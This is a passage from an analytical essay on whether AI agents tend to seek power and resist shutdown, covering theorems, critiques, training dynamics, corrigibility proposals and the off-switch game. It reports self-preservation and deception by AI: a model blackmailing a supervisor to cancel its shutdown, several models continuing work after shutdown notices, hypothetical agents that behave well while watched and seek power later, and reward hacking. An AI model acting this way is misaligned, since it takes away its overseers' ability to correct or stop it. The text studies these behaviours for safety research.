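The problem does not arise for *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose any lottery, so no expected-utility maximiser would prefer any other position, as long as it loses nothing by getting that power. Both agents in the example could then get an outcome worth 1.

Absolute power is an idealisation, but nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because expected utility changes gradually with the lotteries available. Suppose an agent could give any one outcome a probability of 0.97, leaving 0.01 for each of the other three. This power would be worth 0.99 to the easily pleased agent, slightly less than the power to exclude, which already gives it everything it wants. It would be worth 0.97 to the agent that is hard to please, almost twice as much as the power to favour.

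How much risk an agent would take depends on what it already has. Suppose failure is worth 0 and the agent's alternative is to use the power to favour. The easily pleased agent should then try for absolute power only if its chance of success is above 5/6, while the threshold for the other agent is 1/2. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute control than about agents with many rivals, for whom seeking power is risky and means giving up other things.

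An agent might also dislike power-seeking in itself. Tarsney suggests that an observer who knows nothing about the agent's preferences should consider this no more likely than an attraction to power, so the overall tendency to seek power may remain. But this reasoning does not apply to designers who can reliably produce such an aversion, because they know something about the agent's preferences. Tarsney's results also leave open whether one agent's power reduces another's, and Tarsney does not argue that real AI systems will have even roughly random goals.

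### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Thorstad accepts the mathematics of Turner and colleagues but raises three challenges to the conclusions people draw from it. In an earlier working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad also challenged Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model of regions and resources.

Thorstad calls the first challenge *premise shifting*. The theorems suggest that agents will tend to avoid shutdown. In arguments about catastrophe, this claim usually answers the objection that people could switch off an agent trying to disempower them. It does not show that the agent would try to disempower them.

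Thorstad also finds that the theorems give little support to the conjecture that agents will gather resources at other agents' expense. An agent with high POWER might use it to benefit humanity or save the whales, and a preference for keeping options open may be too weak to justify causing a catastrophe.

This challenge is right that catastrophe does not follow directly from the theorems. But avoiding shutdown still matters by itself, because an agent with a fairly harmless but mistaken goal could cause damage if people could not stop it, even if it had no wish to control anyone.

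### Dreamland

The second challenge is *threat durability*, or whether a danger would survive an easy fix. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move between freely but never leave. Only harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep, happens there. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there.

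In the earlier example with ten states where an agent could stay forever, shutdown was best for one permutation in ten. Suppose the shutdown state is replaced by Dreamland, a set of 91 dream states where the agent can also stay forever. There are now 100 such states, and the best one is in Dreamland for 91% of permutations. If this correctly predicts that the agent will choose Dreamland, designers can make an agent safe by telling it about Dreamland. But if the prediction fails because a sensible agent would see that the dream states are all much alike, then counting states was also a poor way to predict that the agent would avoid shutdown.

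Defenders of the theorems can reply that we should count only differences that the agent's goal might depend on. If all the dream states have the same reward, Dreamland is again best in only one case out of ten. People do build goals around differences in the outside world, such as whether a robot has delivered a package, but few goals would depend on differences between imaginary sheep.

But this reply requires an argument about which differences matter. If the nine outside states also shared one reward, Dreamland would be best half the time. The same issue affects Gallow's model, which treats desires for different outcomes as independent. If the four later prizes in "Take or Wait?" were the same to the agent, it would wait only 50% of the time. So any prediction about whether an agent will avoid shutdown depends on which outcomes its goals group together.

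### Whether other possible goals tell us about this one

Thorstad's third challenge is that permutations are *motivationally inert*, meaning that an agent acts on the goal it has, not on rearrangements of it. Suppose a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to assign these values to the four acts, 18 make a crime the best choice, but this does not mean the person had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal. Adding more crimes to the list would raise the proportion without making the person any more dangerous.

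To apply the count to an agent, one has to argue that its designers could easily have produced one of the other goals. Thorstad doubts this for an intelligent system that learns about human values from reasonably good, if imperfect, training. Turner and Tadepalli extend the result to agents that do not optimise, but this does not show which goal a particular system will have.

Turner and colleagues partly anticipate the challenge. They say that we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power only when we have no other information, and that designers usually try to specify a good function. But they add that designers may still find it hard to specify one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

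Designers may also not know which reward function they have specified. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes a designer, Alice, whose robot uses software to recognise terrain types and bases its rewards on the results. Alice wants the robot to avoid lava, but the software produces arbitrary values for lava, so the reward function does not penalise it. The robot drives into the lava and is destroyed. The mistake made the rewards arbitrary, as in the permutation argument, but the robot did not protect itself.

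The paper proposes that a robot should treat the reward function it receives as evidence of what its designer meant. If two reward functions would lead to similar behaviour in the training environment, the robot should consider both equally likely to be the intended one, whichever the designer wrote down. A robot that reasons this way has grounds to avoid lava even if nobody told it to.

The number of outcomes a designer overlooks could greatly affect whether an agent prefers shutdown. Suppose a designer gives shutdown a reward of 0.9 and a lower reward to every other outcome they think of. If they overlook five outcomes whose rewards are independent uniform draws from 0 to 1, the probability that shutdown is still best is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If they overlook 50, it is about 0.5%. But if the agent treats all 50 alike, giving them all the same random reward, the probability is 90%. Thorstad's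 confidence in well-trained agents is therefore reasonable if they generalize to unfamiliar outcomes as their designers intended, but much less reasonable if each unfamiliar outcome is a separate chance for error.

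## How training could produce a preference for control, and what experiments show

Designers usually make an agent by training a neural network, a large collection of adjustable numbers that turns inputs into actions. Training changes those numbers until the network's behaviour earns high reward. Designers rarely write goals into the agent directly, so whether it prefers control depends on how training shapes the network.

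Training could produce a preference for control in at least three ways. Designers may reward the agent for having options, as with the room-counting robot. The agent may learn a goal for which control is useful. Or it may form a habit of keeping options open because doing so tended to come before high reward, and the training algorithm reinforced it.

A habit can persist after it stops being useful. Suppose a delivery robot waits in a building's hall, close to every room, until it learns where the next parcel must go. If engineers start announcing each address in advance, a robot whose only goal is to deliver parcels will wait at the address instead, but one with a habit of waiting in the hall will still go there, at least until more training changes the habit.

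### A reward for control

Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, tested an explicit bonus for empowerment. Their agents had to cross small grid worlds, some with locked doors and keys, and got a reward of 1 only when they reached a goal, which ended the episode. Without other guidance, an agent may take a long time to find such a reward by chance.

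The bonus approximates empowerment using two networks that predict the agent's next sensor reading. One receives only the present reading, while the other also receives the agent's action. If the second network predicts much better, the agent's actions strongly affect what it senses, and the bonus is high. Massari and colleagues compared this agent with one that had no bonus and a "curious" one that earned a bonus for unfamiliar readings. The table shows how many time steps each agent needed, averaged over ten runs, with a failed run counted as ten million.

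| Grid world | No bonus | Bonus for control | Bonus for novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rooms joined by closed doors | 6,700,000 | 670,000 | 330,000 |
| Locked door with a key | 2,800,000 | 2,700,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Corridor with a key behind one door and a ball behind another | 250,000 | 210,000 | 280,000 |

The bonus for control made learning about ten times faster in the first world and slightly faster in the third. In the second, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

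Here the bonus was a training aid, and the agents still learned to reach the goal. But a large enough bonus would stop them. Suppose an agent is next to a goal worth 1, the discount factor γ is 0.99, there is no time limit and the bonus is b per step. Waiting one more step earns b and lowers the value of the goal by 0.01. If b is more than 0.01, the agent gets the most reward by never finishing, because finishing would end the bonus.

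Designers who add such a bonus know it is there. The other two routes are harder to notice because nobody has to intend them.

### Goals that fit the training data

The theorems about optimal policies concern most reward functions, including many that no training process would produce. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. The agent may have learned any of these, including ones its designers did not intend.

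In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent could earn the reward by learning either to reach the coin or to reach the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, because the agent played competently but pursued the wrong goal.

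Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a situation it never met in training. One action shuts it down, and the others lead to further unfamiliar states. Some of these states are *recurrent*, meaning the agent can follow a policy that is certain to bring it back to them repeatedly. The agent gets the reward for shutdown once but can collect the reward for a recurrent state many times.

Suppose there are nine rooms, each one step away, and the agent can stay in any of them forever. Its goal gives a reward of 20 for shutdown and 1 per step in any room. At γ = 0.9, staying in a room is worth 10, so the agent prefers shutdown. Now swap the rewards for shutdown and one of the rooms. That room is now worth 200 and shutdown is worth 1, so the agent avoids shutdown. Neither reward affected what the agent did in training, so the new goal fits the training data as well as the old one.

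Any of the nine rooms can be used for the exchange, so Turner and Tadepalli's result about multiple permutations applies. If n recurrent states qualify, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine rooms, that is at least 90%. The true share may be higher. For example, if the shutdown reward were 5 instead of 20, the agent would do better by staying on in all ten arrangements.

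A recurrent state qualifies if the agent's visits to it, discounted from the next step onwards, add up to more than 1. For a room k steps away in which the agent can stay, they add up to γᵏ⁻¹/(1 − γ). Such a room can therefore be at most 1 step away at γ = 0.5, 22 steps away at γ = 0.9, and 459 steps away at γ = 0.99. So the result is strongest for far-sighted agents.

### The conditions behind the result

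Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and call for research on how likely they are to hold. Some are technical, such as a finite number of states and actions, while others are central to the proof.

One assumption of the theorem is that no reward is negative. Suppose shutdown is worth −1 and each room −2 per step. The agent prefers shutdown, since staying in a room at γ = 0.9 adds up to −20. If we swap the two rewards, shutdown is worth −2 and staying in a room −1 per step, or −10 in total, so the agent still prefers shutdown. It now prefers shutdown in all ten arrangements. An agent that has learned to value each further step negatively may prefer its work to end, and the theorem does not apply to it.

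Another assumption is that the agent cannot get from the new situation back to any state it knew in training. This guarantees that the exchanges never involve a reward that training has already settled. But the proof also requires that the agent could not have reached the new states during training. Suppose a far-sighted robot trained in a warehouse with an open door and never went out. If its goal had included a very large reward outside, it would have left, so such a goal does not fit the training data. Yet exchanging rewards among the outdoor states could produce such a goal. The argument is therefore more secure when people move an agent to a new place than when the agent could always have gone there itself.

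Critics most often attack the assumption that training is equally likely to produce any of the goals compatible with it. Thorstad's objection to counting possible goals applies here too, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that experience carries over to new situations. For example, a person who has learned not to steal will probably walk away from somebody's unattended pet albino snake, even if they have never seen one before.

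Thorstad argues that modern networks, like this person, learn features that many situations share, such as whether something is theft, and apply them to unfamiliar cases, though not perfectly. An agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests in familiar situations could honour them in new ones too.

CoinRun supports both sides to some extent. The agent learned a wrong goal that fitted the training data. But if that goal had been drawn at random, with a separate reward for each unfamiliar state, the agent should have headed for arbitrary places when the coin moved. Instead, it ran to the end of the level, a simple feature that had coincided with reward throughout training. So to predict whether an agent will avoid shutdown, we need to know which features its training linked with reward and how those features apply to shutdown, which we cannot learn by counting the compatible goals. Thorstad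 accepts the related worry that current training may include too little experience of shutdown requests or catastrophic risks.

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) starts with an agent that does not resist shutdown and examines how fragile that behaviour is. It models shutdown as a set of "safe states" that the agent cannot leave once it has entered them. Even if learned features do carry over to new situations, as Thorstad expects, designers still need to know how different a situation can be before those features no longer carry over.

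An agent may also behave well in training to serve goals that its designers did not intend. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent with far-reaching goals of this kind, which behaves as its supervisors want as long as it expects them to penalize bad behaviour. This earns high reward, which reinforces those goals. Once the agent detects that training is over, it seeks power more openly. The argument explains how training could preserve such goals, but it assumes that the agent already has them and can predict how people will respond.

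### What reward does to a network

Turner came to doubt that his theorems, which Krakovna and Kramar build on, are very informative about trained networks. The theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal. In training, however, reward is a signal that the algorithm uses to adjust the network. When an attempt earns a high reward, the algorithm makes the computations behind it more likely to recur. A network can learn to play a game very well without representing reward, let alone trying to maximize it.

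In 2024, Turner described still being proud of having turned a vague idea into mathematics, but sometimes imagining retracting *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* so that it would stop leading people to treat optimal policies as a practical guide to what reinforcement learning will produce. Turner has not withdrawn the mathematics, but doubts the assumption that training with a reward function would produce a policy that is optimal for it.

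*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats this as a reason for caution about the later results too. Krakovna and Kramar avoid part of the problem by allowing their agent to learn a goal that differs from the training reward, but they still assume that it learns a single goal and acts optimally on it.

Turner prefers to think of a trained agent as having many separate inclinations. In this view, which he and Quintin Pope call *shard theory*, training strengthens each inclination in particular circumstances, and similar circumstances later trigger it. A person, for example, may care more about a friend in the room than about one far away, without maximizing any fixed quantity. Similarly, an agent might guard its access to a computer when writing software and give it up readily when chatting. A preference for control would then be a matter of degree, depending on how many situations trigger it and how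 strongly, which makes the third route, habit, more important than the proofs suggest.

### Habits that pay in many tasks

Companies train language models with reinforcement learning on many kinds of tasks, such as mathematics and programming. Habits that help with most of these tasks are reinforced more often than habits that help with only one.

Suppose a company trains an agent with 1,000 practice attempts. If all of them are on one task, a trick for that task and a general habit both get 1,000 attempts' worth of practice. If they are split evenly among ten tasks, a trick for any one task gets only 100. If practice on one task strengthens the general habit half as much for the others, the habit gets 100 + 0.5 × 900 = 550 attempts' worth for each task. With the same total training, more variety therefore favors the general habit.

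*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for such pressures and tests it on several models and training methods. The framework, called Trait Selection Decomposition, breaks a change in how common a trait is into the training pressures that caused it. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. The main example of such a strategy is *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about what will earn a high reward and acts on that.

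Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from *reward-hacking*, in which a model earns high reward by doing something its designers did not intend. A simulated boat that learned to spin in circles was hacking its reward, but it was not seeking reward because it had no concept of it. A model may also refrain from cheating on a programming task only because it expects the grader to notice, in which case it is seeking reward even though it behaves exactly as its designers want. A model's behavior is therefore weak evidence of its motives, including when it keeps its options open.

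A simpler model in *Physics of RL* shows when a general habit, such as reasoning about reward, should become dominant. Each attempt at a task either includes reasoning about reward or does not, and training increases the share of the kind that earns more reward. With a single task, reasoning about reward can become dominant because it works better from the start or because the AI gets better at it faster. Adding tasks strengthens both effects if what the AI learns about reward transfers between tasks at least as well as its task-specific skills do. Even a habit that is very rare at first can then become dominant if training is varied enough.

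The model leaves a lot out. For instance, it assumes that getting better at a task directly does not help a model that reasons about reward, and it sorts every attempt into only two kinds. *Physics of RL* offers the model as a source of hypotheses and proposes testing them on small language models in which researchers can measure each quantity.

*Physics of RL* remarks that much of this mathematics could equally describe patterns of thought other than thinking about reward, such as instrumental power-seeking, if they raise reward in enough of the training tasks. But thinking about what the grader wants can help in any task where the model can guess this, while keeping options open helps only where the model may learn something before it has to commit. In a short task with clear instructions, keeping options open wastes steps, just as the detour through room A does for a robot that already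 knows it wants room B.

Varied training should favour option-seeking if many of the tasks are long and unpredictable enough that models do better when they save backups or keep some of their budget in reserve. It should discourage option-seeking if most tasks are short and fully specified. Even a strong habit of saving backups might not lead a model to avoid shutdown. The model would also have to treat its own continued operation as an option to preserve, and training would have to reward this or at least not discourage it. The prediction about varied training is therefore evidence about reward-seeking, and it applies to option-seeking only if someone shows that option-seeking earns more reward across the tasks a model actually trains on.

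Even for reward-seeking, the experimental evidence is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They used invented documents to teach each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions did what the grader wanted more often.

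vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*, in which a program can check the answers. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce it, or the effect may depend on something particular to o3. Two models are too few to tell.

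### Models that worked on after a shutdown notice

Experiments on shutdown have drawn more attention. In a 2025 experiment that Thorstad describes, Lynch and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 4 access to fictional emails. The model could work out from the emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

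This is certainly resistance to shutdown, but it could have several causes. The model may have acted to continue a task or to keep itself running. It may also have treated the scenario, with its secret and deadline, as a thriller and continued the plot in the usual way. Language models are first trained to predict human writing, which includes many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. Replacing the shutdown with an event that does not affect the model, such as the closure of another department, would help show whether the shutdown itself mattered.

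In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of mathematics problems, using a command to request each one. Partway through, the model received a notice that its next request would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still went on to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

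These rates are less surprising because the models had a task to finish and their instructions didn't suggest that the shutdown had any purpose except to interrupt it. Schlatter and colleagues therefore added a request to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When they specified that the request applied even if shutdown interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over any other instruction.

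Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, thought unclear instructions might explain such results. In 2025 they explicitly told three leading models that to comply, they should keep requesting the next problem as usual, and the models stopped resisting shutdown. Resistance also disappeared when the stated reason for the shutdown was that the models would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system.

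The second result is hard to reconcile with a strong wish to survive, because a model with such a wish should resist more when it learns that the shutdown is permanent. A model could still have a weak wish to survive, which a clear instruction or a good reason might outweigh.

Confusion probably doesn't explain Grok 4's 67% rate, because the prompt had already addressed the conflict between shutdown and the task. More likely, the model gave the original task more weight than the request to accept shutdown. That would fit the fall to 2% once the prompt specified which took priority. If so, an operator could not rely on an ordinary request to make the model accept shutdown.

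Thorstad accepts that these experiments show resistance in some models and some situations, and that future systems will probably show it too unless developers intervene. But Thorstad disputes the inference from this to resistance that could lead to a catastrophe. None of the models was doing anything harmful when the notice came. The evidence comes mostly from one kind of task, and a simple request to comply largely limited the resistance to Grok 4, which already had a reputation for being less safe than its rivals.

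These are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from the results, but weaker reasons for confidence about later systems. The three models that resisted most were also the most capable of the thirteen. All three date from 2025, so today's stronger models may resist at quite different rates, whether higher or lower.

### Telling the explanations apart

A model that resists shutdown in order to finish its task has no preference for options as such. It resembles Omohundro's chess robot, which stays on because it cannot play when switched off. This explanation competes with the idea that models value control for itself, but it fits the idea that control is useful for many goals. The resistance is a small example of the latter only if the model recognised that shutdown would prevent it from finishing the task. A model that continued with the next problem out of habit would produce the same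 results.

Further experiments could separate these explanations. The table shows what each predicts about a model that resisted at first.

| Explanation | Prompt explains exactly how to comply | Another system will finish the problems | Shutdown comes after the last problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misunderstood | Resistance stops | Resistance continues | Resistance stops |
| The model wants the task done | Resistance may continue | Resistance stops | Resistance stops |
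| The model has a strong preference for keeping its options | Resistance continues | Resistance continues | Resistance continues |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda's result covers only the first column, and it is evidence against a strong preference for options in the models they tested. The last column would be the most informative. If a model has finished its work and still takes steps to avoid shutdown, confusion about the task and a wish to finish it are poor explanations, but imitation might still explain it. To test for this, experimenters could describe the same event once as the end of an artificial mind and once as a routine restart of a program. A model that is acting out a familiar story should behave differently under the two descriptions, even though its options are the same in both cases.

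A model might also want options without caring about shutdown, so tests should not rely on shutdown alone. An experimenter could adapt Shin and Ariely's game with disappearing doors, letting a model spend a few steps that would otherwise earn reward to keep access to files or tools its task does not require. If the model spent those steps even though it understood that it would never need the access, task completion would not explain the choice. If it stopped once the experimenter promised to restore access on request, it probably wanted the options. If it continued, it might only have a habit of holding on to things, as Shin and Ariely concluded about their players.

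To find out where a preference came from, researchers would have to compare versions of one model from different stages of training, as Højmark and colleagues did for reward-seeking. If a version that had only learned to predict text already resisted shutdown as often as the finished model, imitation would be the most likely source. If resistance grew during reinforcement learning and grew faster with more varied tasks, that would suggest a general habit. Behavioural tests might still miss a preference that clear instructions outweigh. *The Veto Variable* treats it as an open question whether the most advanced trained systems internally represent shutdown as a cost. Answering it would require examining the network's internals as well as its behaviour.

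## When an agent's options conflict with human oversight

Suppose a trained agent does represent shutdown as a cost. That alone doesn't bring it into conflict with the people who oversee it. The argument for conflict has four premises:

1. The agent values states from which it can achieve much.
2. People's power to correct or stop it removes some of these states.
3. The agent can act to keep them.
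4. Nothing else it values outweighs keeping them.

A simple inequality shows how the premises fit together. Let g be the probability that people will stop the agent if it leaves their controls alone, and f the probability if it interferes. Let L be what the agent would lose by stopping, and C what interfering would cost it. An agent that maximises expected utility interferes if

(g − f) × L > C.

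If interfering would lower the probability from g = 10% to f = 2% and L is 100, the agent will interfere at any cost C below 8. The argument therefore holds only if L is large, g is well above zero, f is lower than g, and C is small.

### What would make the premises false

An agent loses little by stopping if it has nearly finished its task or cares mainly about the near future. If it receives a reward of 1 per step and would otherwise run forever, its loss L from stopping is 10 at a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Thornley (2024) proves in *The shutdown problem* that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up early on to influence whether someone later presses its shutdown button. Designers cannot simply make agents impatient, because an agent needs some patience to be useful.

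Oversight also does not hinder an agent if people stop it only when stopping serves its goal. An agent that may have misunderstood its goal, or may be pursuing it badly, can gain from correction. *The Veto Variable* therefore limits its argument to agents that regard their goals as settled and do not expect an override to correct a mistake.

Some agents cannot interfere with their own shutdown. Thornley's example is MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, which doesn't know that people could shut it down and couldn't stop them. Its preferences therefore make no difference to whether it shuts down. This protection lasts only while an agent's abilities remain limited. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues consider it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its makers but cannot. They compare this to adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating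 coil in a toaster that burns bread.

Finally, the agent may value something more than its own options, such as respecting people's wishes. Valuing people's welfare may not be enough. *The Veto Variable* points out that a welfare goal would keep an agent from destroying humanity, but not from making sure that the few people who hold the off switch never use it. Suppose the goal adds up the welfare of ten million people, ten of whom hold the switch. Even if those ten lost all their welfare, the total would fall by only a millionth.

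This calculation assumes that only those ten are harmed and that the agent sees no value in their oversight. An agent that expects their corrections to improve its work has a reason to preserve the switch, and that reason does not weaken as the population grows.

### When one party's control reduces another's

Control is *rivalrous* if one party can have more of it only when another has less. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* shows that control need not be rivalrous, using the example of a group ordering a pizza. Everyone likes mushrooms and green peppers, but would defer to anyone who suggested other toppings. Each of them could get any pizza with certainty, so each has absolute power.

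People sharing a pizza can all have full control over its toppings only if they would give way to one another. If one person insists on anchovies and another refuses to allow them, at most one can have full control over whether the pizza has anchovies. Tarsney concludes that power is at least partly rivalrous among agents that want different things and will not defer to one another.

An AI agent and its overseers can both gain options. A faster computer, for example, lets the agent do more and its overseers ask for more. But both can have full control over whether the agent keeps running only if at least one of them would defer to the other when they disagree. People need oversight most when they disagree with the agent, so the agent has to be the one that defers.

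### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists correction. Such an agent must let its programmers alter it or turn it off, and must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it even when it modifies itself or creates other agents.

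Their *shutdown problem* is a small test case. The task is to find a utility function that gives an agent reason to do the following:

1. Shut down when someone presses its shutdown button.
2. Not try to prevent anyone from pressing it.
3. Not try to cause anyone to press it.
4. Create other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise pursue its normal goal.

An obvious approach is to reward the agent for shutting down once someone has pressed the button. Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that someone presses the button. The agent can raise or lower that chance, but the effort reduces the value of its work to 9. The table shows the agent's expected utility for three sizes of reward.

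| Reward for shutting down | Leave the chance at 50% | Lower it to 10% | Raise it to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 18 | 14 | 9.9 | 17.1 |

An agent tries to stop people from pressing its shutdown button if the reward for being shut down is too low, and tries to make them press it, perhaps by doing harm, if the reward is too high. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) nevertheless proposes agents that have shutdown as a goal, and argues that designers can overcome the risk of manipulation.

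A reward that matches the value of the agent's work removes both incentives, but the match may not last. If the agent's prospects improve from 10 to 30, a reward of 10 is too low again. *Utility indifference*, a technique due to Stuart Armstrong, keeps adjusting the reward to maintain the match. Write U_N for the agent's normal utility, U_S for a utility function that favours shutting down, and a for the agent's action before anyone decides about the button. If someone presses it, the agent gets U_S plus an adjustment

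f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a],

where E stands for the expected value. The agent then expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button, so it will pay nothing to change the chance of a press.

Soares and colleagues found two problems with this adjustment. One is that the agent will also give up nothing to keep shutdown working. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It would not accept even a slight delay to make the machines stop when someone presses the shutdown button, because the adjustment cancels any penalty for leaving them running.

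The other problem is that the agent plans as if nobody will press the button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. But the agent could build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent values this plan at 10. It builds the arm, although this doesn't make heads more likely.

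Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem. They considered the machinery problem harder because the compensation that makes the agent indifferent also causes this problem.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) generalises results of this kind to agents that can observe only part of their environment. In its model, an agent that is shut down receives a reward of 0 forever, while a faulty reward function gives positive rewards even in states that people consider catastrophic. An agent that only maximises expected reward therefore has reason to prefer a catastrophe to shutdown.

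### The off-switch game

Utility indifference is meant to make an agent neutral about shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead gives the agent an incentive to let people keep the off switch. The robot in the paper tries to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person allow it or switch the robot off.

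Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A person who knows which case holds will allow the action only if it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot gains 4 by letting the person decide, much as the forest's owner gains by waiting for the survey.

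Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is never worse for a robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action it is considering could be either good or bad. They compare this result to Good's theorem.

People also make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e in either case, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

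This equals 2 when e is 0.4, so the robot no longer gains by deferring if the person errs more than 40% of the time. At 50%, the person's choice carries no information, and deferring is no better than tossing a coin.

Suppose a robot is considering an action that would do as much good if it is right as harm if it is wrong. If the robot thinks the action is probably right, it should defer to a person only if that person errs less often than the robot expects to be wrong itself. A robot that is 99% sure should not defer to someone who errs 2% of the time. A robot that is completely certain expects to gain nothing by deferring even to a perfect judge, and expects to lose by deferring to anyone who might err.

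A robot should not always let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. In other cases, the robot may be more confident than it should be. Designers could make it less certain, but a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies is less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error. Five statistics are still enough to determine what the robot does.

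### When the robot's model is wrong

The off-switch game assumes that the robot's uncertainty includes the truth about what people want. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen if a programming error violates this assumption. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework to which the game belongs.)

In Carey's example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to a person, with equal chances, and a safe one is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that the robot's reward function contains a sign error, which makes it value the bad outcome at +54. A robot with this error prefers the risky action whatever it believes about the person, so an order to stop doesn't change its preference. The resulting loss of 50 occurs in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the person would do better not to use the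 robot.

Hard-wiring the robot to obey a shutdown command helps. The person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys. The payoff is 1 when the robot works properly and 0 when it doesn't, which averages 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the states in which the command works if it can. Carey therefore recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system contains large errors. The robot would also need some incentive to keep the module.

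Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot test its own model by obeying for a trial period, and keep obeying if the model predicts the person's orders poorly. Carey answers that a bad model can pass this test. If the robot cannot tell a good action from a bad one, it will treat them as the same action and predict the person's orders perfectly. It may then carry out the bad action every time.

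Soares and colleagues raised a related worry about relying on uncertainty. A robot told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure which drugs produce the most of it. It would have reason to find out, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

### When people's answers are unreliable

A robot may not defer to a human even if its model is sound. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes Rob, an AI assistant that can book a hotel for Alice or ask her first. By Rob's estimate, the hotel's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking it is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, Rob books only when the value is positive, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob should book without asking once ε is above about 1.2%.

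If Alice errs 2% of the time, her refusal would raise the probability that she dislikes the hotel from 10% to 84%. Rob would still expect to do better by booking, because she has at most 10 to lose and as much as 90 to gain. Good's theorem on the value of information assumes that the agent makes the final choice, but deferring gives that choice to Alice. A robot can therefore be willing to listen to her but unwilling to defer.

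Neth accepts that a robot with reasonable initial beliefs should not always obey people who make mistakes. But those beliefs may be as hard to specify as a reward function, and the off-switch game was meant to spare designers that difficulty.

The 1.2% figure also depends on which mistakes people make. Neth assumes that Alice is as likely to refuse a hotel she would love as one she would barely like. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. This person allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means more errors. If Alice errs this way, Rob should ask her as long as her overall error rate is below about 8%. Rob can therefore defer to a less reliable person than under Neth's assumption, although a more confident robot would again need a more reliable one.

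Neth also doubts that every agent would value the information. Agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes, or that lack precise probabilities, may avoid evidence that could mislead them. Good's theorem also requires an agent to be certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly. An advanced agent should not be certain of this, because exact revision is too demanding for realistic computers.

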